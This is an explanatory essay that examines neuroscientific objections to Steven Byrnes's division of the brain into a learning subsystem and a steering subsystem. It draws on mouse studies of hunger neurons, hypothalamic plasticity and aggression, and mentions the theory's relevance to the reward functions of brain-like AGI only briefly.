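# Objections to dividing the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem

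## What does the two-part picture of the brain claim, and what would count against it?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem is the large part and includes the cortex. On Byrnes's account, it does nothing useful for the animal until experience has trained it. The steering subsystem is small and lies mostly at the base of the brain. Its contents come from the genome and include reflexes such as swallowing and drives such as hunger and the dislike of pain.

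Byrnes sets out the division for a practical purpose in an online series, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical machine with the broad competence of a human being. Byrnes argues that if engineers built one on the brain's principles, its source code would include a reward function, the rule that scores what happens and so trains the learner. The function they chose would shape the machine's goals. The brain already has something that plays this role, so it is useful to know what it is and where it sits. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who had been asking since 2016 how evolution trains the cortex, took up the division in *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*.

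Most of the objections come from biology. The hypothalamus, which belongs to the supposedly fixed part, changes with experience, and the cortex, supposedly useless at first, has a good deal of structure early on. Whether such facts count against the theory depends on exactly what Byrnes claims, which is narrower than "the cortex learns and the brainstem doesn't".

### Which structures go where

Byrnes gives his anatomical list in the second post of the series, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, which he last revised in January 2026.

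| Structure | In plain words | Where Byrnes puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex | The folded outer sheet of the brain. Byrnes includes the hippocampus, which stores memories of events, and part of the amygdala, a cluster of cells important in fear and reward | Learning |
| Striatum | A mass of cells beneath the cortex with a large role in habits and choice of action. Byrnes includes the nucleus accumbens, the lateral septum and another part of the amygdala | Learning |
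| Cerebellum | The densely packed structure at the back of the head, best known for smooth movement | Learning |
| Thalamus | A hub that exchanges signals with the cortex | Mixed; much of its work serves the cortex's learning |
| Pallidum | A group of cells that receives much of the striatum's output | Partly steering |
| Hypothalamus | A small region that regulates hunger, thirst, temperature and hormones | Steering |
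| Brainstem | The stalk between brain and spinal cord, which runs breathing, swallowing and arousal | Steering |

Byrnes says that over 90 percent of the human brain learns from scratch. The cortex and striatum make up about 80 percent of the brain by volume, and the cerebellum about 10 percent. He used to assign the whole telencephalon, the division of the forebrain that contains the cortex, striatum and pallidum, to the learning side. In July 2024 he took the pallidum out because he had come to see parts of it as an extension of the brainstem's arousal system. He also expects minor exceptions, perhaps "some little nucleus" on the learning side that runs a useful behaviour without training.

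Byrnes holds that even the earliest vertebrates had both parts, so the division is not between old and new. He rejects the "triune brain", the discredited theory that a mammalian brain sits on top of a reptilian one.

### What learning from scratch means

In Byrnes's sense, a structure learns from scratch if its outputs at first help the animal no more often than random outputs would, and become useful only through a learning algorithm that runs within the animal's lifetime. A deep neural network with random starting weights fits this definition, as does an empty flash drive. He suggests the hippocampus as the model case for neuroscientists, because the ability to recall events is valuable but a newborn has nothing to recall. He extends the idea to all of the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, which he regards as very elaborate memory modules.

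Byrnes's claim that the cortex learns from scratch differs from the old idea of a blank slate. He allows the genome to specify the learning rules, the rules that turn stored content into output, the large-scale wiring diagram, and settings such as how fast each region learns and at what age, but not to supply useful content. The cortex could have 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 patches and still learn from scratch. Innate structure in the cortex, however elaborate, therefore counts against the claim only if it does something useful for the animal before any training.

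Byrnes gives both nature and nurture a role. If the cortex starts out useless, the steering subsystem has to produce every useful thing that an untrained newborn does, and he thinks it can. The mouse brainstem, for instance, has a circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to a circuit for running away. Learning can also serve an innate goal. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can tell whether a song is good but doesn't specify how to sing one, so the bird would have to learn by trial and error. Biologists would rightly call the resulting song innate even though the bird had learned it from scratch.

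The most important distinction for what follows is between learning from scratch and plasticity, which is any lasting change in the nervous system that activity, chemistry or experience triggers. In software terms, plasticity means only that a program has variables that can change, as nearly every program does. A video game, for example, tracks the player's health and inventory, but nobody considers that learning.

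Byrnes calls the brain's equivalents idiosyncratic mutable variables, meaning stored settings that experience changes by a specific evolved rule. His examples come from the two main steering structures, the hypothalamus and the brainstem. In mice that keep winning fights, a connection in the hypothalamus grows stronger and makes the animal more aggressive, so its strength works as a tally of victories. Rats that repeatedly run dangerously short of salt develop a higher baseline appetite for it, also through the hypothalamus. The superior colliculus, a brainstem structure that turns the eyes toward sights and sounds, holds a visual map, an auditory map and a map of eye movements. It keeps the three aligned and can correct them when an experimenter fits the animal with prism glasses.

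To distinguish such a variable from real learning, Byrnes asks how many parameters experience can change, and whether the system would work better after training if it were larger. A larger neural network usually does work better, but it hardly makes sense to talk about a larger victory counter.

Suppose that a setting can take any of 256 values. An animal with one such setting can end up in only 256 different states, however eventful its life. With a million such settings, the number of possible end states is 256 to the power of a million, which has about 2.4 million digits. No evolved rule could have provided for more than a tiny fraction of those states, so which one the animal ends up in has to depend on its history.

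The superior colliculus shows why the raw count of possible end states needs care. Byrnes guesses that its alignment might take eight adjustable numbers. Each map needs a scale and an offset in both the horizontal and vertical directions, which makes four numbers per map, or eight if two maps must line up with a third. If each number can take 256 values, there are 2⁶⁴ possible end states, or about 18 billion billion. But these states only stretch or shift the same maps, and none could record a face or the way home. The number of independent settings is a better guide than the number of states, and whether those settings can hold content that evolution could not foresee is a better guide still.

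Byrnes concedes that the line between a learning algorithm and a mere variable is blurry in principle, but reports that every example of plasticity he has come across falls clearly on one side. That report rests on his own sorting, which critics should question. If a borderline case counts as a mere variable because it was found in the hypothalamus, no such case could count against the theory. A fair test would classify each case before looking at which region it came from. The chemistry of the synapse can't settle the classification either, since the same kind of strengthening could serve a counter in one place and a learning algorithm in another.

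### Steering, and why each part needs its own senses

In the third post, *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering*, Byrnes compares the steering subsystem to business logic, programmers' term for code full of rules for specific cases, such as tax software that attaches an extra form whenever a ledger passes a certain sum. One rule in the brain might raise goosebumps when the body is cold. Another might respond to underfeeding by triggering hunger, starting to reward the cortex for getting food, and reducing growth and fertility.

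As the hunger rule shows, some of the steering subsystem's output goes to the body and some goes up to the learning subsystem as training signals. Reward is the most important of these signals. A human cortex and a squirrel cortex may run roughly similar algorithms. But in Byrnes's deliberately simplified example, the human brainstem rewards social status and the squirrel brainstem rewards burying nuts, so the two animals learn to do different things. Likewise, a single program can learn chess or Go, depending on its reward function.

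Byrnes calls the components of the brain's reward function innate drives. They are the root reasons why some things attract us and others repel us. An explicit goal, such as getting out of debt, is different because it develops from both these drives and what the brain has learned, and no gene encodes the concept of debt.

Both parts of the brain process sensory input. Sight goes to the visual cortex and also to the superior colliculus, and taste goes to an area of cortex and also to a nucleus in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. Neuroscientist David Linden's *The Accidental Mind* describes this duplication as a sign of clumsy evolutionary design. Byrnes replies that a brain that learns from scratch needs it.

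In the example of the mouse and the bird, a dark shape that expands in the upper part of the visual field often means a predator, and a mouse that has to learn this by trial and error may be killed on its first encounter. Genes that connect a detector for such shapes to the circuit for running therefore give the mouse an advantage. The visual cortex may well learn to represent expanding dark shapes, but which neurons do so will depend on the animal's history and on the random state from which learning began, so genes cannot specify a connection to those neurons in advance. The detector has to be in tissue whose layout the genome does control, and that tissue needs its own visual input.

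The same reasoning applies to concepts such as popularity and soy sauce, two of Byrnes's examples, which exist only in the learning subsystem. The steering subsystem has no access to them unless some further mechanism provides it. Byrnes thinks such mechanisms exist and proposes some in later posts.

The argument holds if its premise is true. But if part of the visual cortex came with a detector for looming shapes in a predictable place, genes could connect that detector to the running circuit as they would anything else. Byrnes can therefore explain why there are two visual systems, but their existence doesn't prove him right, because Linden's account of accident and accretion predicts them too. Fruit flies, which have no cortex, fit Byrnes's version because smells reach both the fly's learning centre, the mushroom body, and a separate region called the lateral horn.

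### The evidence Byrnes offers

If the cortex starts out useless, other parts of the brain must control any useful behavior in a newborn. Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that cortical control of the eyes, face, head and limbs is absent at birth and emerges slowly over the first year and beyond. He is cautious about this kind of evidence. Researchers have disagreed for decades over whether newborns really imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, since flashing lights and bursts of music can also make babies stick out their tongues.

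Another argument starts from the similarity between areas of the cortex. In an adult they handle vision, sound, language and planning, but Byrnes believes they run much the same algorithm with different settings. If so, training must account for most of the difference between them, just as one neural network design can learn to produce text, images or robot movements. The inference is good, but it depends on the cortex being uniform, and he acknowledges that opinions differ on this. Cortical areas vary in their number of layers, mostly between three and six, and in the shapes of their cells and their long-range connections.

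Some wiring also looks random at the smallest scale. Granule cells, tiny neurons that number about 50 billion in the human cerebellum alone, mix incoming signals into a great many combinations, which neuroscientists call pattern separation. If each granule cell receives a random selection of the nearby signals, the cells downstream can't use any given combination until they learn what it stands for. Byrnes points out that genetically identical fruit flies differ in the corresponding connections, and that the entire human genome, at under a gigabyte, comes to about a sixth of a bit per granule cell. He is not sure that the fly result carries over to vertebrates. Granule cells occur in many but not all areas of the cortex, so the argument is stronger for the cerebellum than for the cortex as a whole.

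His own confidence comes mainly from having spent years assuming the hypothesis and trying to explain many facts from neuroscience and psychology under it, without getting stuck. Outsiders should give this less weight than he does, because he both chose the facts and judged the explanations.

Like Byrnes, the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly holds that the cortex learns from scratch. In a 2017 book, George Ellis and Mark Solms drew a similar line between "hard-wired" and "soft-wired" domains. Byrnes counts among his opponents evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution gave the mind specialised modules. He also includes anyone who speaks of "evolutionary pretraining", the idea that the cortex resembles a network that evolution has already trained. He suspects that most neuroscientists have never asked the question in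 this form.

### Counting cell types

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, February 2026) provides new support for the two-part picture. Chen and Macosko used recent atlases that sort the neurons of the mouse brain into types according to which genes are active in them, and compared the number of types in each region with the number of neurons. They found the greatest variety in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum, while the regions of the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum mostly repeat the same few types in slightly different proportions. Neuroscientists had long expected the cortex to be the most varied part of the brain, and one prominent estimate gave it as many as 1,000 types.

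Chen and Macosko describe both patterns as power laws. If a region has N neurons and T types, then T = cNᵏ, where c is a constant and the exponent k sets how fast the number of types grows with region size. They call the relation sublinear in the learning subsystem (k below 1) and superlinear in the steering subsystem (k above 1). They give no numerical value for either exponent in the text, so readers have to judge the contrast from the plotted points. In an invented example, a region ten times as large has about 1.6 times as many types if k = 0.2 and about 16 times as many if k = 1.2.

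Under a superlinear law, larger regions have fewer neurons per type. That cannot continue indefinitely, so the law can at best describe the range of region sizes in a real brain. The comparison is also between regions of one species. Chen and Macosko make a separate claim that learning structures have kept a similar number of cell types over evolutionary time.

Patrick Mineault, a computational neuroscientist who used to regard cell types as an "implementation detail", discusses why they would be related to drives in an essay that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *Cell types*. A genome has no room to list individual connections, but it can give a class of cells a molecular identity and make that class connect to another. A reflex with its own inputs and outputs therefore needs cells with their own identity. Chen and Macosko give the example of swallowing, which requires dozens of muscles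 to contract in order and must adjust to breathing and to what is in the mouth and stomach. A brain region made of hundreds of such circuits should contain many types of cell, and the hypothalamus and brainstem do.

This is evidence about how much the genome specifies separately in each region, but it is much weaker evidence about algorithms. A memory chip and a processor both consist of a few kinds of component in enormous numbers, but they are wired differently. We would expect a general-purpose learner to have a repetitive structure like the cortex's, but that repetition does not show that the connections start out random. The variety in the hypothalamus is what we would expect if it contained many built-in rules, though some of its cells may still be able to learn. The thalamus complicates this further because it is among the diverse regions, yet according to Byrnes much of its work is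 to help the cortex learn.

A separate atlas supports the basic contrast but qualifies it. In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) sorted about four million cells from the mouse brain into 5,322 clusters. They too found more types of neuron in the lower part of the brain than in the upper part. But the types in the lower part are closely related to one another, while the fewer types in the upper part are highly divergent. This does not quite fit Chen and Macosko's description of "highly discrete, bespoke cell types" in the brainstem and hypothalamus. Closely related types may still have different connections, which gene activity alone will not reveal.

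Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring the subsystem concept and for help during the writing, and they thank Marblestone for conversations. The cell counts don't depend on Byrnes's theory, but the interpretation of them as the signature of learning and steering was developed with his input, so it should not count as independent support.

### Three claims that can fail separately

Objections often treat the division as one claim. It contains at least three.

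One claim is about where learning happens. Byrnes places open-ended learning in the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and sees little or none of it in the hypothalamus and brainstem. To refute him, an experimenter would have to show that the hypothalamus or brainstem stores arbitrary content in many independently adjustable parameters, since he can accept that experience adjusts a single one. The experimenter would also have to show that the region keeps acquiring such content after losing its connections with the learning structures. Otherwise, a change in hypothalamic activity after training may only reflect something that the cortex or the amygdala has learned.

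The claim about what is present before learning would be damaged if a patch of cortex, striatum or cerebellum produced a specific, useful behaviour in an animal with no relevant experience. Researchers would also have to show that the patch generates the behaviour itself rather than passing on a signal from the brainstem. It is hard to establish that an animal has no relevant experience. Byrnes notes that a three-month-old infant has had about 4 million waking seconds to learn from, and that learning may begin in the womb. Both points are fair, but defenders can explain away almost any finding as learning in the womb unless they say which prenatal signals could have taught the behaviour.

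The claim that matters most for AGI is that all human desires, including compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from an innate reward function centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, as Byrnes argues in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. The word "indirectly" makes this hard to test one desire at a time, because some chain of learning will nearly always lead back to food, comfort or company. A better test would look for an innate drive that originates elsewhere, such as a genetically specified attraction or aversion that arises in the cortex and stays as strong without any contribution from the hypothalamus and brainstem.

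The claims about location, starting states and goals can fail separately. If the hypothalamus learned as the cortex does, the claim about location would be false, but the claim about goals could still hold, since what the hypothalamus learned might still serve as reward. An innate detector in the amygdala would break the rule about starting states without showing that the brainstem learns anything. And the cortex could start out entirely random and still take some of its goals from outside the steering subsystem. Byrnes expects minor exceptions and has not said how many would be too many, so the importance of any one counterexample depends on how much of an animal's useful behaviour it reassigns from one subsystem to the other.

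## Does the hypothalamus learn?

Experience physically changes the hypothalamus. *RNA-sequencing Reveals Altered Gene Expression in the Ventromedial Hypothalamus*, a study of how the smell of a predator affects the region, lists pregnancy, lactation, dehydration, mating and fasting among the events that reshape its cells and connections, and dates the first observations of such changes to the 1980s. The simplest objection to Byrnes, that the hypothalamus is plastic, is therefore correct, but his theory already allows for adjustable settings there. A finding that the hypothalamus stores information evolution could not have built in, such as the smell of one particular rival, would be a more serious problem for the theory.

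### How fasting changes the hunger cells

AgRP neurons, named after a protein they release, lie in the arcuate nucleus at the base of the hypothalamus. If researchers switch them on in a mouse that has just eaten, the mouse searches for food and eats as though it had been fasting. The neurons do this partly by inhibiting "satiety neurons", which normally limit eating, in the nearby paraventricular hypothalamus. Fasting also makes AgRP neurons more active. The usual explanation is that they respond to leptin, insulin and ghrelin, hormones whose levels in the blood change as the body uses up its energy stores.

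Fasting also changes the wiring. A small group of cells near the satiety neurons has the opposite effect on eating, because these cells excite AgRP neurons. *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance* (Walker, Lowenstein and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments on the synapses, or contacts, through which these cells signal to AgRP neurons. The number of these excitatory synapses increases when an animal uses more energy than it takes in. The increase depends on NMDA receptors, proteins that let a synapse grow stronger when the cells on both sides of it are active together. Deleting the receptors from AgRP neurons prevented the increase, and the mice ate less and weighed less.

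The hippocampus also uses NMDA receptors to store memories, but it can store any of an enormous number of different memories. As far as these experiments show, the synapses onto AgRP neurons become more numerous when food is short and less numerous when it is plentiful, so their possible end states lie on a single scale from weak to strong. A mouse with twice as many AgRP neurons might eat more, but there is no reason to think it would know more about food.

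This conclusion depends partly on the method. Counting synapses, or measuring the average current they produce, gives one number per animal, so the result will look something like a dial whether or not individual synapses carry different information. To rule out richer storage, an experiment would have to show that the same synapses strengthen in the same way whatever the animal has experienced. For example, the AgRP neurons of mice that had gone hungry in different cages would have to be indistinguishable.

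Fasting has the opposite effect on satiety cells, the arcuate neurons that reduce appetite. They lose some of their excitatory connections from neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus. Fasting therefore both strengthens the drive to eat and weakens the signals that restrain it, as we would expect of a good evolved rule.

Dehydration also alters the shape of hypothalamic synapses and of the support cells around them. The activity of thirst neurons drops soon after an animal starts to drink, before the water can dilute its blood, but a fixed reflex from the mouth and throat could produce this without any learning. Neither finding suggests that thirst neurons store an animal's memory of where to find a stream.

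### Hunger cells that respond to predictions

AgRP neurons do more than track the body's energy stores. Reed, Reichenbach and colleagues (2023) explain in *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice* that the sight or smell of food silences these neurons before the animal takes a bite. The drop in activity is largest in fasted mice and when the food is rich, and it lasts only if calories follow. When mice encounter a flavoured gel for the second time, the neurons stay quiet only if the gel contains calories.

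Walker and colleagues looked for the opposite effect, a rise in activity when the animal has reason to expect a shortage. They used fibre photometry, in which neurons carry a protein that glows when they are active and an optical fibre picks up the combined light. They took food away at the start of the night, when mice normally begin to eat most, and AgRP activity rose within an hour. The rise had a time constant of 1.78 hours, so if it was exponential, it was about 43 percent complete after one hour (1 − e^(−1/1.78)). At that point, blood levels of ghrelin, insulin and leptin had not changed significantly, so these hormones are a poor explanation for the early rise.

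The signal came from excitatory cells in the paraventricular hypothalamus, which Walker and colleagues identified by the gene *Sim2*. The Sim2 cells responded to the missing food faster than the AgRP neurons did, with a time constant of 0.87 hours. Giving the mice a drug that suppressed the Sim2 cells, shortly before removing the food, lengthened the time constant of the AgRP response by about 1.8 hours. Suppressing the same cells the morning after a fast did not change how much the mice ate in the next three hours. By then other signals, perhaps hormones, may have been enough to keep the mice hungry.

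The absence of food alone did not trigger the activity, because when the food disappeared three or six hours before dark, activity in both groups of cells still peaked early in the night. This suggested that looking for food and failing to find it was the trigger. To test this, Walker and colleagues trained mice to get all their meals by poking their noses into a device that delivered one small pellet per poke, and then stopped the pellets. The mice poked rapidly at first and gradually gave up. AgRP activity climbed as the poking declined, and it rose further after each poke that brought no pellet.

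The timing of the Sim2 cells' response also changed. Early in the fast, their activity rose only after a poke had failed, but later it rose before the poke. In reinforcement learning, a learner's reaction to an outcome similarly tends to shift to whatever predicts that outcome. Walker and colleagues suggest that the rise before the poke reflects a prediction that no food will come.

Mice did not evolve with pellet dispensers, so the mouse must have learned about the dispenser and its failure. What it learned changed the activity of its hypothalamus within hours. This is the best evidence for learning in the research on hunger. It shows that a prediction reaches the hypothalamus, but the brain may store that prediction elsewhere. The cortex, hippocampus or striatum could have learned that poking no longer works and passed on the result. Walker and colleagues themselves describe the Sim2 cells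 as conveying contextual information that other processes have already worked out.

Byrnes expects learned information to reach the steering subsystem by some route, but experimenters can test whether this prediction comes from outside the hypothalamus. Once the Sim2 cells had begun to respond before each poke, they could silence the inputs from the cortex, the hippocampus and the other learning structures in turn. If the early response persisted throughout, the hypothalamus would be a strong candidate for where the brain stores the prediction. A complementary experiment would block synaptic change in the Sim2 cells during the fast but leave their ordinary signalling intact.

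The hypothalamus may also hold a simple memory. Walker and colleagues think that the burst of Sim2 activity early in a fast may strengthen the synapses onto AgRP neurons, which could help those neurons stay active after the burst has faded. The synapses would then keep a record of recent failure to find food, but only as a single quantity, with no information about the dispenser or the cage.

AgRP neurons can also help train the rest of the brain. Reed and colleagues put mice in a distinctive box for 30 minutes on three days and gave them sweetened cereal there. When later tested on a full stomach, mice that had been hungry during training ate more in that box than in another familiar one, but mice that had been well fed during training did not.

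The researchers then left the food out of the training. They used light to switch on the AgRP neurons of well-fed mice, then switched the neurons off while the mice were in the box. These mice also ate more there later, as did hungry mice whose AgRP neurons the researchers had silenced in the empty box. A drug that activated the neurons throughout training had no such effect, even when cereal was available. The mice seem to have associated the box with the drop in AgRP activity, which normally means that food has arrived. This fits well with Byrnes's picture, in which the hypothalamus signals that something good has happened and the brain uses that signal to learn about things the genome could not have specified, such as this box. The experiments do not show where the memory of the box is stored, so they illustrate the division of labour but do not prove it.

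The lasting salt appetite of rats that have repeatedly run short of salt is easier to classify. When a reader asked Byrnes how this could fit with a hard-wired hypothalamus, he replied that the genome seems to be implementing a rule to eat extra salt after repeated shortages. The case would be different if the same hypothalamic cells also recorded which plants or places had supplied salt, but the reported effect does not require that.

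### Winning makes a mouse more aggressive

The critics have stronger evidence from fighting. The most important centre for attack in male mice is the VMHvl, the ventrolateral part of the ventromedial hypothalamus. Certain cells there with an oestrogen receptor are necessary and sufficient for attack, even in males with no social experience. In *Experience-dependent plasticity in an innate social behavior is mediated by hypothalamic LTP*, Stagkourakis, Spigolon and colleagues (2020) studied why males that win fights become more aggressive. They placed a smaller male in each test mouse's home cage on five consecutive days. Most of the 138 test mice attacked and grew more aggressive, and the effect was still present three months later. About 23 percent never became aggressive.

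In the winners, a connection from the posterior amygdala to the VMHvl had undergone long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting increase in the strength of a synapse after certain patterns of use. To test whether this change helped cause the aggression, Stagkourakis and colleagues used light to strengthen the connection on three successive days in mice that had met no other animals. On the fourth day, these mice attacked an intruder sooner and for longer than untreated mice did. In another group, the researchers weakened the connection after each encounter, and those mice were about as aggressive on the fifth day as on the first. So the strengthened connection contributes to the effect of winning.

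Strengthening the connection after every encounter made the mice reach their normal maximum aggression faster but did not raise that maximum, at least against small opponents. On the sixth day, the researchers introduced a larger, unfamiliar male in a new arena, conditions that usually discourage attack. The mice with the strengthened connection attacked him far more than the others did. Aggression could evidently still rise above the level that ordinary victories produce.

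Testosterone explains some of the difference between mice, but it is unclear how much. Males that never attacked had slightly less testosterone before their first encounter, and their levels stayed the same while the winners' levels rose. Stagkourakis and colleagues implanted six of the peaceful males with pumps that released testosterone, and all six began to attack, while none of the six given a dummy treatment did. In three treated males they recorded from, fighting now strengthened the connection as it does in ordinary winners.

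But the pumps raised testosterone to an average of 39 nanograms per millilitre, compared with 17 in trained winners. The experiment therefore shows that a large dose is sufficient, but not that natural differences in the hormone determine which mice respond. Stagkourakis and colleagues point out that the hormone may have strengthened the connection only indirectly, by making the mice fight.

*How Aggression Leads to More Aggression*, an account of the study from Caltech, where most of the work took place, compares LTP to turning up the volume on a signal. This fits Byrnes's reading of the connection as a tally of victories. Nothing in the result suggests that the connection records who lost, where the fight took place or which tactics worked.

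Later work suggests that winning changes VMHvl cells in more than one way. Dayu Lin of New York University and colleagues studied mice that had won fights on one, five or ten consecutive days. According to The Transmitter's *Synaptic changes shape winning mice into bullies*, the VMHvl cells of mice with one or five days of wins had more dendritic spines, the small outgrowths on which many synapses sit. After five days, the input from the posterior amygdala was also stronger, and the cells received more spontaneous signals, partly through temporary local connections within the VMH.

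By the tenth day, the number of spines and the spontaneous signals had returned to the level of inexperienced mice, but more of the spines had the large mushroom shape that has room for extra receptors. The cells' excitability also changed during the winning streak. Only the ten-day winners were still more aggressive after a week alone. Artificially strengthening the pathway set off some of the same changes, and inactivating it prevented them.

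In Lin's interpretation, a single victory may be luck, but a long run of them is good evidence that a mouse can fight. If so, the VMHvl records both how aggressive the mouse should be and how firmly that level is established. This takes a few variables instead of one, but they are all about fighting in general, and evolution could have specified each of them.

The ten-day winners attacked unfamiliar opponents faster than familiar ones, which is harder to explain with a single setting because something in the brain was telling individuals apart. That information could come from another region and combine with a general setting in the VMHvl. The final analysis included only males that attacked and won consistently, according to NYU's description of the data, *Artificial Triggering of the Plasticity Cascade in VMHvl Cells Enhances Aggression*, so it can't show what an unpredictable mixture of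 wins and losses would do. Studying such a mixture would be a good test of Lin's interpretation.

Lin's group also found that testosterone did not rise when they strengthened the pathway, so testosterone may make the change easier without being the signal that produces it. Winning also has effects outside the hypothalamus. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, in *History of winning remodels thalamo-PFC circuit to reinforce social dominance*, found that it changes a pathway from the thalamus to the prefrontal cortex. Some of what a mouse learns from winning may therefore be stored in the learning subsystem, as Byrnes would expect.

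### The attack centre comes to distinguish places and sexes

Averages over a whole population of cells can show little more than whether overall activity rises or falls. Studies that follow many individual cells in the VMHvl have found a more complex pattern.

Krzywkowski, Penna and Gross (2020), in *Dynamic encoding of social threat and spatial context in the hypothalamus*, gave each mouse a home chamber joined by a corridor to a far chamber. One day they shut the mouse in the far chamber with an aggressive male, who attacked it. The next day they let the mouse explore again with no other animal present. Of 343 cells, 27 percent were now active in the chamber where the mouse had lost, and another 23 percent in its home. Before the fight, few cells had responded differently in the two places. A single setting that makes the whole region more or less active can't explain this, because different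 cells responded in different places.

Still, the cells may represent danger and safety instead of particular rooms. Two thirds of the cells that responded to the far chamber had also been active throughout the attack. The VMHvl might therefore have a fixed set of danger cells that any frightening place can activate once the rest of the brain has learned which places are frightening. The region receives input from the subiculum, the main output of the hippocampus, and from the lateral septum, which Byrnes counts as part of the learning subsystem. A useful follow-up would have mice lose fights in several different rooms. If every room activated the same danger cells, the memory of the rooms would probably be stored elsewhere. If each room activated its own cells in the VMHvl, and those cells differed from mouse to mouse, the case that the VMHvl learns would be much stronger.

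Krzywkowski and colleagues also stimulated VMHvl cells directly with light, which bypasses the normal input. The stimulation made mice flee after a defeat but not before one. This rules out the simplest defence, that all the change happens before the signal reaches the VMHvl. Something must have changed in the VMHvl itself, in the regions it acts on, or in the general state of the defeated animal's brain. The change could still be a simple switch from attack to retreat, so the experiment doesn't show that the plasticity beyond the inputs stores anything detailed.

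The attack centre also seems to learn the difference between males and females. Remedios and colleagues (2017), in *Social behaviour shapes hypothalamic neural ensemble representations of conspecific sex*, found that male and female intruders activated overlapping groups of cells in inexperienced males. The groups separated as the males gained social and sexual experience, but not in males that could investigate other mice but were prevented from mounting or attacking them. Thirty minutes of sexual experience with a female was enough to separate the groups, and the male attacked a male intruder the next day.

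In Neuroscience News' *Nature or Nurture?*, co-author Ann Kennedy says the hypothalamus used to seem more like plumbing than a computer, but it "exhibits plasticity and computation." Byrnes can agree with both words, since a pocket calculator also computes without learning anything. Evolution also had every opportunity to provide for the distinction between male and female mice. The genome might supply two groups of cells whose responses separate only when mating provides the right signal, much as puberty begins only when hormones trigger it.

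This explanation would be weaker if the cells' responses separated arbitrary categories just as easily. A built-in switch would not be enough, for example, if experimenters could make the same cells distinguish intruders by an artificial scent without any change in the cortex or amygdala. The review *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* describes experiments that hint at such flexibility. Mice learned to poke their noses into a port for the chance to attack another mouse. VMHvl cells responded little to the poking at first, but after training they became active before, during and after each poke. The port is as arbitrary as the pellet dispenser in the hunger experiments, and the result has the same weakness. The cells' activity clearly reflected a learned association, but another part of the brain may have stored it.

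### Learning whom to avoid

The most serious challenge comes from research on mice that lose fights. Osakada, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *A dedicated hypothalamic oxytocin circuit controls aversive social learning*, studied why a mouse avoids the winner for weeks after a single defeat. The fights lasted about ten minutes. A day later, the loser's social interaction had fallen to 20 percent of its earlier level, according to *Findings May Offer Insight into Social Disorders Found in Humans*, a statement from NYU Langone Health, New York University's medical centre.

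The cells responsible are at the front of the VMHvl and have receptors for oxytocin, a hormone that also acts as a signal within the brain. The Transmitter's *Newly found hypothalamus circuits shape bullying behaviors in mice* reports that after a defeat, these cells fire when the loser meets the winner again. They do not fire when it meets the same mouse before the fight, or a different mouse afterwards. When the researchers activated the cells with light, mice avoided other mice, whether aggressive or not.

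The learning requires oxytocin during the fight. Painful pokes and pinches, similar to bites, activate nearby oxytocin-releasing neurons while the VMHvl cells are also firing. Mice without the oxytocin receptors, and mice given a drug that blocked them during the defeat, did not learn to avoid the winner. The same drug had no effect after the fight, which suggests that oxytocin helps to form the memory but is not needed to keep it. Lin, who led the work, calls the combination of oxytocin and active cells "a recipe for synaptic potentiation" and compares the result to the way animals learn to fear a sound that comes before an electric shock.

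A general increase in sensitivity can't explain this, because it would have made the cells respond more strongly to every mouse, and they responded to only one. A mouse that could remember whether to avoid each of 20 rivals would need only 20 yes-or-no settings, though these allow about a million end states. The kind of information the settings can hold is what matters, as with the superior colliculus. Evolution can give a mouse a dislike of bites, but not of the individual scent of a mouse that hasn't been born yet. A larger store would also be useful, because it could distinguish more rivals. If the hypothalamus stores this information, it meets both of Byrnes's criteria for real learning, though only on a small scale.

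A defender might reply that the brain identifies the winner elsewhere, and that only the weight attached to this identity changes in the hypothalamus. The identification probably does happen elsewhere, since the VMHvl receives information about other mice from the medial amygdala. But changing the weight would still be learning. The cerebellum also works on patterns of input that other cells have prepared, and Byrnes calls what it does learning. If the synapses that respond to one rival can change while those that respond to another stay the same, then the synapses store which mice are enemies, even though other cells recognise them. To place the learning outside the hypothalamus, the defender has to claim that the signal reaching it already means "the mouse that hurt me".

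That could happen if the VMHvl cells provided a training signal during the fight. Pain and oxytocin would make them fire, and their output would train the amygdala or another learning structure to associate the winner's scent with danger. That structure would then activate the VMHvl cells at the next meeting. Blocking the oxytocin receptors during the defeat would disrupt this learning, while blocking them later would have no effect, as Osakada and colleagues found. AgRP neurons, which are also in the hypothalamus, train an animal through their activity, with no sign that they store the result.

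I don't think the present evidence establishes either explanation. The local one is simpler, because the oxytocin reaches cells that are already active and that later respond to the winner. But simplicity is a weak argument in a region with so many connections, and the division into learning and steering subsystems predicts the other explanation.

An experiment could test whether the learning happens in the hypothalamus or upstream of it. A mouse would lose fights to two rivals, A and B, and also meet a harmless mouse, C. Before and after the defeats, researchers would record the activity of the VMHvl cells and of the incoming nerve fibres that carry information about the three animals. If the fibres become more active in response to A and B, at least part of the learning has happened upstream. If the fibres' activity stays the same but the VMHvl cells now respond to A and B and still ignore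 C, the change is in the hypothalamus.

The next step would be to weaken only the synapses active when A is present. Stagkourakis and colleagues used light to weaken a whole pathway to the VMHvl, so this is possible in principle, but picking out the synapses for one rival would be much harder. If the mouse then approached A but still avoided B, the two rivals would have separate entries, and if it approached both, they would share a setting.

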